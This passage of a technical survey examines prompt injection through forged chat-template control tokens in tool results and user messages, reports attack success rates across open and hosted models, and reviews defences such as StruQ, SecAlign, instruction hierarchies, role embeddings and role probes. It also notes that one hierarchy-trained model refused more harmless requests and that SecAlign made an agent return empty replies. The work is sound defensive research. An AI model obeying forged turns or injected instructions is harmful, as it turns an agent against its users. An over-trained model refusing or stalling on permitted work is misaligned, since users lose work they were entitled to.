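With κ = 1 and β = 20, the role name "tool" after a real marker at position 2 scores 2 + 20 × 2 = 42. The role name "user" after an imitation at position 8 scores 8 + 20 × (1 + η), which is 28 if η = 0 and 48 if η = 1. When η = 1, the imitation scores higher, so the network attributes the attacker's text to the user. If the training conversations contain no imitations, f is 0 everywhere and η does not affect the network's output, so training on them cannot favour the safe setting, η = 0, over the unsafe one, η = 1. Nobody has found this exact network inside a deployed model. The example shows only that a model could follow either rule and still behave perfectly on clean data, so experiments are needed to determine which rule a real model follows.

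### Identical text, different tokens

Zhan and colleagues designed an experiment that keeps every character of a prompt fixed and changes only the token IDs. An agent calls a tool, and the tool's output contains a forged block that ends the tool result and opens a new turn with the attacker's instruction. One version of the prompt encodes the forged markers as control tokens, while the split version encodes them as ordinary tokens.

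A difference between these two versions could have another cause. Splitting a marker also lengthens the prompt, by 7 to 33 tokens in this experiment, and an unfamiliar token sequence can by itself change a model's behaviour. The experiment therefore includes a matched control, which keeps the control tokens and splits ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result until the token count matches the split version's. The toy tokenizer can do the same with the text abc@@c.

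| Version | Token IDs | Number of tokens | Contains the control token? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control token | 6, 8, 3 | 3 | yes |
| Split | 6, 4, 4, 3 | 4 | no |
| Matched control | 5, 3, 8, 3 | 4 | yes |

The identity gap is the attack success rate of the matched control minus that of the split version, measured on the same cases. It estimates how much the control token contributes beyond the characters that spell it. If anything, the estimate is too low, because the matched control breaks words where the tokenizer never would, and any harm from this odd tokenization lowers its success rate and shrinks the gap.

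The test cases came from InjecAgent, 400 for each of its two kinds of attack. In "direct harm" the injected instruction asks for a harmful tool call, and in "data stealing" it asks the agent to send out the user's data. An attack counted as successful if the agent's next step called the attacker's tool. On Llama-3.1-8B, direct harm succeeded in 98.2 percent of cases with control tokens, 97.8 percent in the matched control and 39.7 percent in the split version. The identity gap, which is the matched control's rate minus the split version's, is 58.2 points when calculated from the unrounded rates. The extra tokens alone lowered the success rate by less than half a point.

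| Model | Attack | Plain labels | Split | Matched control | Control tokens | Identity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | direct harm | 51.6 | 39.7 | 97.8 | 98.2 | 58.2 |
| | data stealing | 53.4 | 49.1 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | direct harm | 0.0 | 11.1 | 71.1 | 71.5 | 60.0 |
| | data stealing | 8.0 | 27.2 | 92.7 | 92.3 | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | direct harm | 31.1 | 26.2 | 84.8 | 85.0 | 58.6 |
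| | data stealing | 57.8 | 39.3 | 78.6 | 76.9 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | direct harm | 20.4 | 75.3 | 83.4 | 84.8 | 8.1 |
| | data stealing | 41.6 | 89.5 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 0.5 |

The "plain labels" column gives the success rate of the same injection with role names in everyday words and no markers. It serves as a baseline for the split column, since an injection can also succeed by persuasion. On Llama-3.1 and Seed-OSS-36B, the spelled-out markers did no better than plain labels, and usually worse, so without the control tokens the attacker gains no advantage from the template on those two models. On GLM-4.5, the template still adds 11 to 19 points.

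The gap persisted under several checks. Zhan and colleagues moved the extra tokens next to the marker to test whether disruption there mattered. Placing them just before the marker changed the gap by at most 1.4 points. Placing them just after it changed the gap appreciably only on Llama-3.1, where it stayed above 40 points. Two differently arranged forged blocks gave gaps of 55 and 62 points on the same model, and they reproduced the result with a second inference engine on every model they tried. Whether the forged turn claimed to come from the system or the user hardly mattered on Llama-3.1 and Qwen3-8B, but on GLM-4.5 the spelled-out user marker worked much better than the spelled-out system marker.

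### The exception, and an earlier null result

On Qwen3-8B, the control token adds little because the model responds to the marker's text. Changing one letter in the split markers lowered attack success on this model by 39 points, but changed it by less than 10 points on the other models. Size makes some difference within the Qwen3 family, since Qwen3-32B has an identity gap of 18 points on direct harm.

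Qwen3-8B writes out its reasoning before it acts. With reasoning switched off, the success rate of the split version, which spells out the marker, fell from 75.3 to 35.8 percent on direct harm, while the versions with control tokens rose slightly. The gap widened from 8.1 to 49.8 points. In most of the additional failures, the model made no tool call. The control token seems to act on the model directly, whereas the spelled-out marker seems to work only if the model reasons that a new turn has begun. GLM-4.5 behaved similarly. Without reasoning, the split version lost most of its success, while the control-token version lost 5 to 16 percent.

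Earlier in 2026, Deng and colleagues compared control tokens with split markers, also on Qwen3-8B, and found no effect. Splitting each marker into single characters lowered the probability of the attacker's tool call only from 100.00 to 99.99 percent. Zhan and colleagues applied the same kind of split to their own cases, and it lowered the attacker's success rate on that model by 54 percentage points. When they measured those cases the way the earlier study had, the effect almost vanished, with the probability falling from 99.998 to 99.860 percent. On Llama-3.1, the same measure fell from 95.5 to 55.7 percent.

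The earlier measurement could not register a drop, because the probability on Qwen3-8B exceeded 99 percent in every case selected for it. The method, as Zhan and colleagues reproduced it, also begins the tool call for the model and measures only which tool comes next, so it cannot distinguish a model that would have made no call from one that obeys.

### What the model responds to

Zhan and colleagues tested which part of the input the model responds to by replacing only the vectors at the marker positions, leaving the control-token sequence unchanged, in all 510 direct-harm cases. On Llama-3.1, using the average of the vectors for the marker's ordinary pieces lowered attack success from 98.2 to 58.4 percent, while using the vector of a control token unrelated to turns left it at 96.1 percent. Qwen3-8B showed a smaller version of the same pattern, with attack success at 84.1 percent for the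 original vectors, 76.9 percent for the average and 86.9 percent for the other control token.

So the model reacts to a kind of vector, not to one specific ID, and on Llama-3.1 the vector of an ordinary token could also produce the full effect. An encoder can guarantee that no control ID reaches the model, but it cannot rule out a similar effect from other input. An attacker who adapted to the defence recovered most of the success it had removed.

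The preference for control tokens seems to come from instruction tuning. Base models, which have not been instruction-tuned, do not finish their turns properly, so Zhan and colleagues could not count successful attacks on them. They instead compared the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, for the attacker's tool and the user's tool at the point where the model chooses between them. The identity gap in logits is the amount by which the attacker's tool outscores the user's tool in the matched control, minus the corresponding amount in the split version.

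| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.15 | 7.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.46 | 0.68 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | −2.60 | 0.33 |

All three tuned models preferred the control token, while none of their base versions did. This may be because instruction tuning shows control tokens only at genuine boundaries, so their vectors come to signal the start of a new turn, possibly with new instructions. However, the strength of the signal varies widely, and three pairs of models is a small sample.

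### Complete agent tasks

InjecAgent counts a single tool call, while AgentDojo runs a task through many steps and counts an attack only if the agent achieves the attacker's goal, which is much harder. On 409 pairs of user task and injected task, the identity gap averaged 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for Qwen3-32B. The gap varied widely by setting. For Qwen3-8B, it was 27.4 points in travel booking and 2.2 in banking.

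Tests on a second set of 224 pairs added Llama-3.1 and Seed-OSS-36B. The gap was positive in all ten combinations of model and setting, and in six of them it was statistically significant in every run. On Llama-3.1, which was tested only on banking, the attack success rate fell from 19.1 percent in the matched control to 6.7 percent in the split version. That is a drop of only 12.4 points, but it removes about two thirds of the successful attacks. The unhindered attack succeeded on only 2 to 41 percent of pairs, so in most cases the gap could not have been as large as those on InjecAgent.

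Zhan and colleagues also forged a block using only tool markers that lack the "special" label, the ones that Hugging Face's option misses. Its identity gap on InjecAgent was 9.4 to 19.9 points on the four models that have such markers. The forged tool result was 18 to 51 points weaker as an attack than a forged system turn.

### When the attacker writes in the user's message

Yang and colleagues got a very different result. Their five models performed simple text tasks such as judging the sentiment of a passage, and the untrusted passage was in the user's message, not in a tool result. The attacker's instruction asked the model to reply with a fixed string, and the attack succeeded if the string appeared. The wording of the instruction never changed, only the markers around it. The system message described the task and gave no warning about injected instructions. These are the average success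 rates:

| Attack | Standard tokenization | Nameless tokenization |
|---|---|---|
| No marker | 62.5 | 62.4 |
| Misspelled markers | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| Forged user turn | 99.9 | 92.8 |
| Forged system turn | 46.9 | 68.0 |
| Forged tool result (two models) | 33.1 | 7.4 |

For the forged user turn, the look of a boundary raised success by 30.4 points (from 62.4 to 92.8 percent), and the control token raised it by only 7.1. Almost all of that 7.1 came from Ministral-3-8B, which lost 32.8 points without the control tokens, while none of the other four models lost more than 2. With a second injected instruction in a different style, the control token made no useful difference on average, with success at 90.8 percent with it and 92.0 percent without.

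The forged tool result fits the fixed-bytes experiment better, but it also rests on one model. Only two of the five templates have a tool role, and the attack never worked on one of those models, Ministral-3-8B. The whole drop comes from the other, Qwen3.8-27B, which obeyed the instruction 66.2 percent of the time with genuine control tokens and 14.5 percent without them. It obeyed the same instruction 89.9 percent of the time when the instruction had no marker, so presenting it as a tool result made the model less likely to obey, even with genuine control tokens.

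A safe encoder can make an attack more successful, as it did with the forged system turn on some models. Under the defence, success rose from 25.7 to 90.9 percent on Llama-3.1-8B and from 8.8 to 51.7 percent on Gemma-4-31B, but fell from 100 to 71.3 percent on Qwen3.8-27B. Yang and colleagues point out that without the control tokens, the forged text stays inside the user's current turn, which the model is about to answer and normally obeys. With the control tokens, the instruction sits in a separate turn, which several of these models apparently gave less weight.

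Yang and colleagues then added a warning to the system message that the user's message was data and that the model should ignore instructions in it. The table compares the forged user turn with and without this warning. "Control" means standard tokenization, and "ordinary" means nameless tokenization.

| Model | No warning, control | No warning, ordinary | Warning, no marker | Warning, control | Warning, ordinary |
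|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.7 | 99.0 | 0.0 | 8.1 | 2.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100.0 | 99.7 | 4.1 | 98.3 | 50.0 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 100.0 | 67.2 | 0.0 | 99.0 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100.0 | 98.0 | 65.2 | 45.9 | 41.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 98.3 | 100.0 |

On Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B, the warning stopped nearly every unmarked injection, but the forged turn with control tokens still succeeded almost every time. The warning covers the user's message, and the control token makes the model treat that message as finished. Removing the control tokens then lowered the forged turn's success rate by 48 and 76 points, respectively. Averaged over all five models, the control token raised the success rate by about 27 points with the warning and 7 without it. But no encoder helped GPT-OSS-20B, which did not follow the warning, and Gemma-4-31B hardly needed one. With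 the warning in place, the forged tool result's success rate on Qwen3.8-27B fell from 53.4 to 0.7 percent.

### How far the two experiments agree

Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B. Its control tokens added 58 points over their spelling in a tool result, 0.3 in a user's message and 48 in a user's message that the system prompt had declared to be data. Much of the disagreement between the studies therefore comes from where the untrusted text starts. An attacker whose text is already in the user's message has the user's authority and gains little by forging another user turn. In a tool result, or in a message that the model has been told to distrust, the attacker first has to make the model treat the text as coming from outside that result or message, and a control token does this far more reliably than its spelling.

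The same idea explains the results for forged system turns written in ordinary tokens, but not for those written with control tokens. In ordinary tokens, the forged turn succeeded on Llama-3.1-8B 39.7 percent of the time from inside a tool result and 90.9 percent from inside a user's message, as expected if text keeps the authority of the place where it appears. With control tokens, the rates were 98.2 and 25.7 percent. If those tokens move the instruction into a new system turn, its original location should matter much less. The studies differ in the requested action, the task and the surrounding prompt, and any of these could be responsible. Testing one injection in both locations, with everything else the same, would help identify the cause, but neither study did this.

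The two studies also differ on spelled-out markers, which raised attack success on Llama-3.1-8B from 63 to nearly 100 percent in one and gave no advantage over plain labels in the other. Despite these differences, operators can conclude that blocking control tokens matters most for agents that read tool results and for applications that tell the model which text to distrust. It does little for an application that puts a stranger's text in the user's message without warning the model, and it could even make one kind of attack more effective there.

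### Roles inferred from style

Ye and colleagues argue that the problem has a more basic cause than markers, and they call it role confusion. In their account, models infer who is speaking from how the text sounds, so text that sounds like a trusted source gains that source's authority.

Their evidence comes from probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They took neutral passages from the web and placed each one inside the markers for every role: system, user, private reasoning, reply and tool result. Since the passages were the same for all roles, a probe could learn only how the markers change the model's internal activity. They then applied the probes to a conversation with GPT-OSS-20B. With the correct markers, the probe gave the tokens in the model's private reasoning an average 85 percent probability of being reasoning. The average was 83 percent with all markers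 removed, and 85 percent with the whole conversation marked as a user's message.

When text written by users appeared inside tool markers, probes on four models still gave it a 76 to 88 percent probability of being user text and never more than a 20 percent probability of being a tool result. These probabilities also predicted whether attacks would succeed. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the success rate rose from 2 percent when the injected command had the lowest probability of being user text to 70 percent when it had the highest. In a separate test, injected text imitated a model's reasoning. Rewording it to remove the characteristic style while keeping the argument reduced the success rate from 61 to 10 percent.

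The paper's conclusion that "the boundary does not exist in latent space", meaning in the model's internal representations, is too strong. If the markers had no effect on those representations, the probes could not have learned anything. Style also cannot account for the gaps of 39 to 66 points in the fixed-bytes experiment, because it is identical in every version. Ye and colleagues' later, more moderate summary, that the marker is one signal among many, is consistent with both sets of results.

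*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that models register role markers, but mainly the distinction between their own messages and others. The study placed the same text in an assistant, a user or a system message and compared the internal states of 25 open-weight models. In 13 of them, the state for the assistant version was clearly different from the other two. This distinction also affects behaviour, since replacing a few components of the internal state made the six edited models stop recognizing their own messages. User and system messages were much harder to tell apart. Moving a text between those two roles changed the model's predictions only somewhat more than changing one ordinary word in a sentence before it. An attacker who forges a system or user turn exploits this weaker distinction. The study did not include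 tool results.

A genuine marker also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow the text it marks over conflicting text. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models contradictory instructions and recorded which one each model followed. They placed the operator's policy at the start, either in the real system message (the developer message on the GPT-OSS models) or as the same labelled text in a user message. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model followed the policy less often when it was in the real system message, by 6 to 49 points, with reasoning on or off. Message boundaries still affected which instruction the models followed, even though the models did not rank messages as their developers intended. When two conflicting lines shared one message, the first won 72 to 95 percent of the time, and separating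 them into two messages lowered that share by 20 to 61 points.

### Hosted models and a possible check

The models in the fixed-bytes experiment are all open-weight and mostly small. Edelman and colleagues tested hosted models by placing imitation markers and user-style text in an agent's tool results. To distinguish mistaking injected text for the user's from a general willingness to do harm, they compared how often a model carried out the same request when it came from the tool result and when it came from the real user. On one group of AgentDojo tasks, Claude Opus 5 complied with 29.7 percent of injected requests and 28.6 percent of the user's, while GPT-5.4 complied with 47.8 percent of injected requests and 49.8 percent of the user's. Across six models, the injected rate was between 63 and 104 percent of the user's rate. The attacker could insert any text, without the filtering that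 some tools apply.

If providers encode forged markers as ordinary text, as the paper assumes, then these models do not meet the requirement that only control tokens count as boundaries. Outsiders cannot check this, so the results could partly reflect providers failing to encode the markers that way. In another test, models had to identify who sent a piece of text that had either misleading content or forged structure, but not both. Gemini 3.6 Flash rarely made errors on misleading content but failed on forged structure, while misleading content caused more errors in GPT-5.4. These differences match those among the open models, where Qwen3-8B relies on the marker's text and Llama-3.1 on its vector.

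A server always has a record of which text came from a tool, so it can check whether the model has attributed that text to the wrong role. Edelman and colleagues trained probes to detect which role the model assigns to text, and raised an alarm when part of a tool result registered as coming from the user. They trained the probes on conversations made of random tokens, with no examples of attacks, and the probes separated clean tool results from successful impersonations almost perfectly. Only whoever runs the model can use the probes, because they need access to its internal state. They also miss injections that don't impersonate anyone.

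*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) tested an adaptation of Ye and colleagues' earlier probes on two newer open-weight models and a broader range of injections. It measured how often a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The role probe scored 0.82 and 0.80 on the two models for attacks that succeeded, and 0.63 and 0.76 for attacks that failed, as expected if mistaking the source helps an injection succeed. A method that measures how far the model's attention shifts away from the user's task did better on the successful attacks, at 0.95 and 0.89, so a detector built only on roles would miss injections that another signal could catch.

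## Training models to respect reserved boundaries

A model learns what a control token means through training. If an engineer reserves ID 8 in the toy tokenizer for the template, the model gains a vector for that ID but has not yet learned to treat the text after it differently. A safe encoder restricts where ID 8 can come from, but it doesn't teach the model what the ID is for.

That training also makes a forgery more useful to an attacker. As *When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues, correct labelling becomes a security requirement once a model has learned to give privileged roles more weight. The training methods below and the encoder therefore depend on each other.

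### Structured queries

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) borrows the remedy for SQL injection by having the developer pass the instruction and the data as separate inputs. A front end joins them with delimiters built from five reserved tokens. It also deletes any text in the data that spells one of these tokens, repeating until none remain, because a deletion can join the surrounding characters into another reserved token. Like any such filter, this one damages legitimate text that quotes one of the tokens.

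The training set starts from ordinary examples, each with an instruction, usually some data, and a correct response. Half stay as they are. In a quarter, the data gains an instruction taken from another example. In the last quarter, the data also contains a fake reply and made-up delimiters, as if the first task were already finished. The correct response is always the answer to the original instruction. If x is the prompt with the injection and g is that good answer, training minimizes

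−log p(g | x).

The injected instructions come from the same collection as the genuine ones, so the model has to learn to tell them apart by their position in the input, not their wording.

The test used 208 prompts whose data ended with an instruction to print a fixed word. A forged exchange with the real delimiters succeeded 96 percent of the time on ordinary versions of Llama-7B and Mistral-7B. It never succeeded on the StruQ versions, as expected given the filter. A better test of the training used slightly altered delimiters, most of which pass the filter and reach the model as ordinary tokens. These attacks succeeded in 61 to 93 percent of cases on the ordinary models and in at most 1 percent on the trained ones, so a model can evidently learn to ignore imitation delimiters.

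It is less clear that the reserved tokens themselves helped. Chen and colleagues also tested delimiters written in ordinary text, with the same training and a filter for that text, and the strongest attack with copied or altered delimiters again succeeded only 1 percent of the time. The filter is still needed after training, because Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the real delimiters would still work as an attack if they got through.

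StruQ has little effect on answer quality. A judge model rated Llama's answers better than an older reference model's 67.2 percent of the time without the defence and 67.6 percent with it, while Mistral's figure fell from 80.0 to 78.7 percent. A bigger limitation is that StruQ suits only programs that can separate instructions from data, since people in a chat are unlikely to label their own sentences. It also resists fixed attacks much better than optimized ones, which a program tunes against the model itself. The strongest optimized attacks still succeeded 58 percent of the time on Llama and 56 percent on Mistral.

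### Training against the wrong answer

StruQ's objective rewards the correct answer without directly penalizing the answer to an injected instruction. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 40 percent and the injected one 30 percent, training can raise the correct answer to 60 percent while the injected one stays at 30. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) attributes the success of optimized attacks to this gap and trains on both answers at once, using preference optimization, which developers otherwise use to teach models which of two replies people like better.

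Let b be the bad answer, and let r(y) be the probability of an answer y under the model in training divided by its probability under the model before training. The objective to minimize is

−log σ(β log r(g) − β log r(b)),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β, here 0.1, sets how strongly the model may depart from its starting point. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of g and cuts that of b to a thousandth, the difference inside σ is 0.1 × (0.69 + 6.91) = 0.76, and the loss falls to 0.38. Nearly all of that comes from the bad answer, which StruQ's objective ignores.

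On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the strongest optimized attack succeeded 89 percent of the time without a defence, 27 percent with StruQ, and 1 percent with SecAlign. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, the rates were 97, 45, and 8 percent. The judge model's scores showed no loss of answer quality with SecAlign.

*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) found the loss in agent tasks, which the test had left out. It applied the recipe to Llama-3.3-70B, and the share of AgentDojo tasks the model completed fell from 59.8 to 6.2 percent.

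SecAlign always placed its practice injections at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore the last instruction in the last message. In an agent's prompt, the operator's instructions come first and the user's request comes last, so the model ignored the request and returned an empty reply. Edelman and colleagues' point about markers applies here too, because "ignore instructions in the data" and "ignore the final instruction" fit the training examples equally well, and the model learned the second rule instead of the first.

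Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the practice injections at the beginning of the data. It also trains the model on its own good and bad answers, whereas SecAlign used answers from an outdated model. When the model was trained on its own answers but the injections stayed at the end, the agent completed 15.5 percent of the tasks. Varying the position raised this to 84.5 percent.

| Llama-3.3-70B | No defence | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
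|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | 59.8 | 6.2 | 84.5 |
| AgentDojo attack success | 14.7 | 0 | 1.9 |
| InjecAgent attack success | 53.8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Optimized attack success | 98.1 | 53.8 | 47.1 |

SecAlign's zero attack success rate on AgentDojo is weak evidence of security, because an agent that does almost nothing is hard to misuse. The jump in task completion to 84.5 percent also calls for some caution, because the undefended model often got stuck in loops or failed to call a tool, and the training happened to fix this. On three other models, Meta-SecAlign lowered task completion by one or two points. The trained 70B model could still work with text that looks like an instruction. When asked to rephrase commands without carrying them out, it succeeded 78.9 percent of the time, compared with 19.8 percent for the original model.

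Meta-SecAlign gives untrusted text its own message role and assumes that no text can escape from it. Chen and colleagues expect "a well-written library" to ensure this, but Yang and colleagues' audit showed that published tokenizers do not do so by default. The low rates in the table therefore depend on the operator preventing such escapes.

### Ranking the sources

Dividing input into instructions and data is too coarse for a chat service, where the user's message contains instructions that the model should follow unless they conflict with the operator's. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao et al., 2024) proposed a ranking for OpenAI's models, which from highest to lowest is system messages, user messages, the model's own output, and tool results. A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction that fits the higher ones and ignore one that doesn't, or refuse if ignoring it leaves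 nothing to do.

The training data covers both compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible instructions, a program splits a request, such as one for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, into parts, scatters them over the ranks, and trains the model to answer as if it had received the whole request. For conflicting instructions, the model learns to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. The first version treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as conflicting.

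To measure the effect, the researchers trained two copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same general data and added the hierarchy examples for only one. That copy did better on all the main attack tests, with the largest gain, 63 percent, in protecting the system message from extraction. Its resistance also rose by up to 34 percent on attacks left out of its training, including injections through tools other than the browser. But it more often refused harmless requests that looked like attacks, and harmless questions about its system message.

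*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the idea to five ranks and adapts the preference objective so that more serious violations count more. In a post, OpenAI reports results for a version of GPT-5 Mini with further hierarchy training. The model's score rose from 0.84 to 0.95 on conflicts between system and user messages and from 0.83 to 0.95 on conflicts between developer and user messages, but stayed at 0.86 on conflicts between system and developer messages. The post's section headed "No capability regressions" lists a fall in the model's win rate in chat from 0.71 to 0.66 and in its preference score from 0.46 to 0.40.

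A model trained on an instruction hierarchy learns how much authority to give each role label, but this training doesn't stop an attacker from forging a label. Even a model that had learned the hierarchy perfectly would give a forged system turn the highest priority.

### Writing the role into every token

Control tokens mark a role only at the edges of a message, so in a long document the model has to carry the information across thousands of tokens. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, suspected that the signal fades on the way, and put it into every token instead. Their model learns one extra vector for each of four roles: system, user, data and output. The input for a token x with role h is the sum

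e(x) + s(h),

where e(x) is the token's usual vector and s(h) is the vector for its role. In the toy system, an ID 8 that a stranger forged inside a web page would arrive with the data vector added, and so would differ from the template's own ID 8. This works only if the server assigns roles from its own record of where each piece of text came from. A server that worked out the roles by reading the markers would be open to the same forgery as before.

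Wu and colleagues trained Llama-2-13B on examples without attacks and then tested it against four kinds of injection. With special delimiters alone, the model resisted 50.6 percent of them on average, and adding the role vectors raised this to 66.4 percent. When the training included injections, the role vectors made little difference, raising resistance from 99.2 to 99.8 percent. They helped more, raising it from 82.9 to 90.3 percent, when the test placed injected text at both the beginning and the end of the data, which the training had not covered. Answer quality changed by less than two points. Wu and colleagues report little protection against attacks that adapt to the defence, and they tested only single exchanges on models of up to 13 billion parameters.

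*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the vector of each data token instead of adding something to it. It splits the vector into pairs of numbers and turns each pair by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). A token whose vector is (3, 1, 0, 2) in an instruction has the vector (−1, 3, −2, 0) in data. The two vectors have the same length and are at right angles to each other. The rotation is fixed, so it adds no learned parameters, but the model needs further training to use it.

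The main test places an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part of a prompt or the data, and gives a high score to models that carry it out only in the first case. After ordinary training without any attacks, the rotation raised this score by 12.3 points on Llama 2 7B and 44.1 on Mistral 7B, with four other models in between. These gains are over models that had special delimiters and a written explanation of which part was data. To check that the rotation was responsible, the researchers restored the injected tokens' unrotated vectors in an otherwise identical prompt, and the model carried out the injection almost twice as often.

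Zverev and colleagues also trained models with the added role vectors and found no consistent improvement over delimiters, whereas Wu and colleagues found a 16-point gain. Both groups trained Llama 2 13B and used the same kind of injection test, but Zverev and colleagues found that attacks on that model succeeded 45.3 percent of the time with delimiters and 44.2 percent with the added vectors. The groups used different versions of the training data, which may explain part of the disagreement. Zverev and colleagues also found that classifiers reading the models' internal states could separate instruction from data perfectly at the first layer with either the added vectors or the rotation. The added vectors lost that advantage in later layers, while the rotation kept most of it.

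### Trained models with and without a safe encoder

Yang and colleagues compared their encoder with both vector methods on three released models. These models share a base model and a training run and differ only in how they separate instructions from data. The table gives percentages; "standard" means the shared encoder and "nameless" means nameless tokenization.

| Separation method | Encoder | Correct answers, no attack | Injection without marker | Misspelled markers | Forged user turn | Forged system turn |
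|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delimiters only | standard | 86.1 | 7.4 | 74.0 | 61.1 | 98.0 |
| Delimiters only | nameless | 86.1 | 7.4 | 74.0 | 60.8 | 66.6 |
| Added vector | standard | 85.1 | 15.5 | 5.4 | 26.0 | 20.6 |
| Added vector | nameless | 85.5 | 15.5 | 5.4 | 2.0 | 63.2 |
| Rotation | standard | 74.7 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Rotation | nameless | 74.7 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

Only the rotation supports the paper's conclusion that trained separation dominates where it exists, leaves the encoder nothing to add, and lowers accuracy by 11.4 points. The model with added vectors lost one point of accuracy, and changing its encoder cut the success rate of forged user turns from 26.0 to 2.0 percent but raised that of forged system turns from 20.6 to 63.2 percent. On the model without either vector method, the same change made forged system turns less successful. An operator therefore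 can't assume that two defences that each help alone will help together, and has to test the combination.

The 11.4-point difference also conflicts with Zverev and colleagues' report that the rotation preserves performance. Both findings may be right, because Zverev and colleagues checked whether models carried out instructions and whether a judge liked their open-ended answers, while Yang and colleagues counted correct answers to 296 text questions. The difference is about 34 questions, which is too many to attribute to chance, but it comes from one small research model. Neither paper shows how the rotation would affect the performance of a large model trained with it from the start.

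### Adaptive attacks and the developers' own figures

Nasr and colleagues (2026) showed in *The attacker moves second* that attacks adapted to a particular defence get past many published defences. Chen and colleagues, who developed Meta-SecAlign, count their own model among the vulnerable ones. They write that prompt injection "is not solved" and regard training as one layer to combine with detection and with limits on what an agent may do. Their own optimized attack succeeded 47.1 percent of the time, but it requires access to the model's weights. An attacker who can only plant text on a web page doesn't have that access for a hosted model, but does for any model whose weights are public.

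For hosted models, the developers' own tests are the main evidence. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives figures from an August 2026 update to the model's system card, its developer's safety report. Attacks in the user's own message succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05 percent of the time. Attacks hidden in material from tools succeeded 3.77 percent of the time against Sol, 3.32 percent against Terra and 2.94 percent against Luna, the two other versions. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result so far on an injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Both companies have since released newer models, described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

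Such rates depend heavily on the test. In the Meta-SecAlign comparison, GPT-5 followed injected instructions in 0.2 percent of AgentDojo cases and in 52.6 percent of cases on a benchmark of simple text tasks. These rates also measure the whole system, so they do not isolate the tokenizer's effect. A low rate could come from an encoder that blocks forged markers, from training that makes the model ignore them, or from a filter that removes the text beforehand. Separating these causes would require measuring something like Zhan and colleagues' identity gap on the hosted model, which only the developer can do if customers can send only text.

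## Glitch tokens and the untrained parts of the vocabulary

Ordinary tokens, like control tokens, get their meaning from training. The third guarantee, that every token text can produce behaves as its text suggests, can therefore fail for a token that received too little training. An attacker could exploit such a token just by typing the right characters, without forging a marker or sending token IDs.

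Neglected tokens arise because developers build the tokenizer before they train the model, often from a smaller and different body of text. A string that is frequent in the tokenizer's text gets its own vocabulary entry, but if it rarely appears in the model's training text, its vector gets few updates and stays nearly meaningless. One document can be enough to create such an entry. The developers of StarCoder2, a code model, published the text used to build its tokenizer, and *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) traced several of the tokenizer's long tokens to a single file that repeated placeholder text to demonstrate long variable names in Java.

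Merging also leaves unused entries in the vocabulary. In the toy tokenizer, ab is unused when every ab in the training text comes before a c. GPT-2's vocabulary contains both a whole Reddit username and the first part of it, which hardly anyone would type by itself. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* traces the origin of almost every strange token on a list from 2023 and treats such leftovers as a separate class.

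### The discovery in 2023

That list grew out of work by Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*. They grouped the tokens of GPT models by the similarity of their vectors and looked at the token nearest the centre of each group, expecting it to be typical. Instead, they kept finding the same odd strings, including usernames and fragments of log files. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", one of the usernames, it answered "distribute".

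Rumbelow and Watkins then had a GPT-3 model repeat each of the 50,257 tokens. It got a few thousand wrong, and ChatGPT failed on 374 of those when it had to repeat them in lists of fifty. They considered 241 of these "merely confused". These were often word fragments such as "ysics", which ChatGPT returned as "physics". The remaining 133 led to stalling, evasive answers, insults or unrelated words. Some prompts gave different answers between runs, even at a setting that should make a model's output repeatable.

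They suggested that the text used to build the tokenizer included scraped web pages that OpenAI later left out of the more carefully chosen training text. Readers traced several of the usernames to a Reddit forum whose members count upwards together, one number per comment. The most active members had posted tens or hundreds of thousands of comments, so their names were very frequent, but anyone selecting meaningful text would have reason to drop the comments. When asked to repeat one of these names, ChatGPT answered "182", so the name may have appeared beside numbers at least occasionally in the model's training text. By 14 February 2023 ChatGPT no longer showed the behaviour, although another OpenAI model still did.

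### Finding neglected tokens by their vectors

In GPT-J, an open model with GPT-2's tokenizer, many of the strange tokens had vectors near the average of all vectors. In the largest version of GPT-2, their vectors tended to lie as far from the average as possible. Rumbelow and Watkins had wrongly guessed that these tokens would have the shortest vectors. Land and Bartolo worked out which signs to look for in different models, which depend on whether a model keeps one table of vectors or two.

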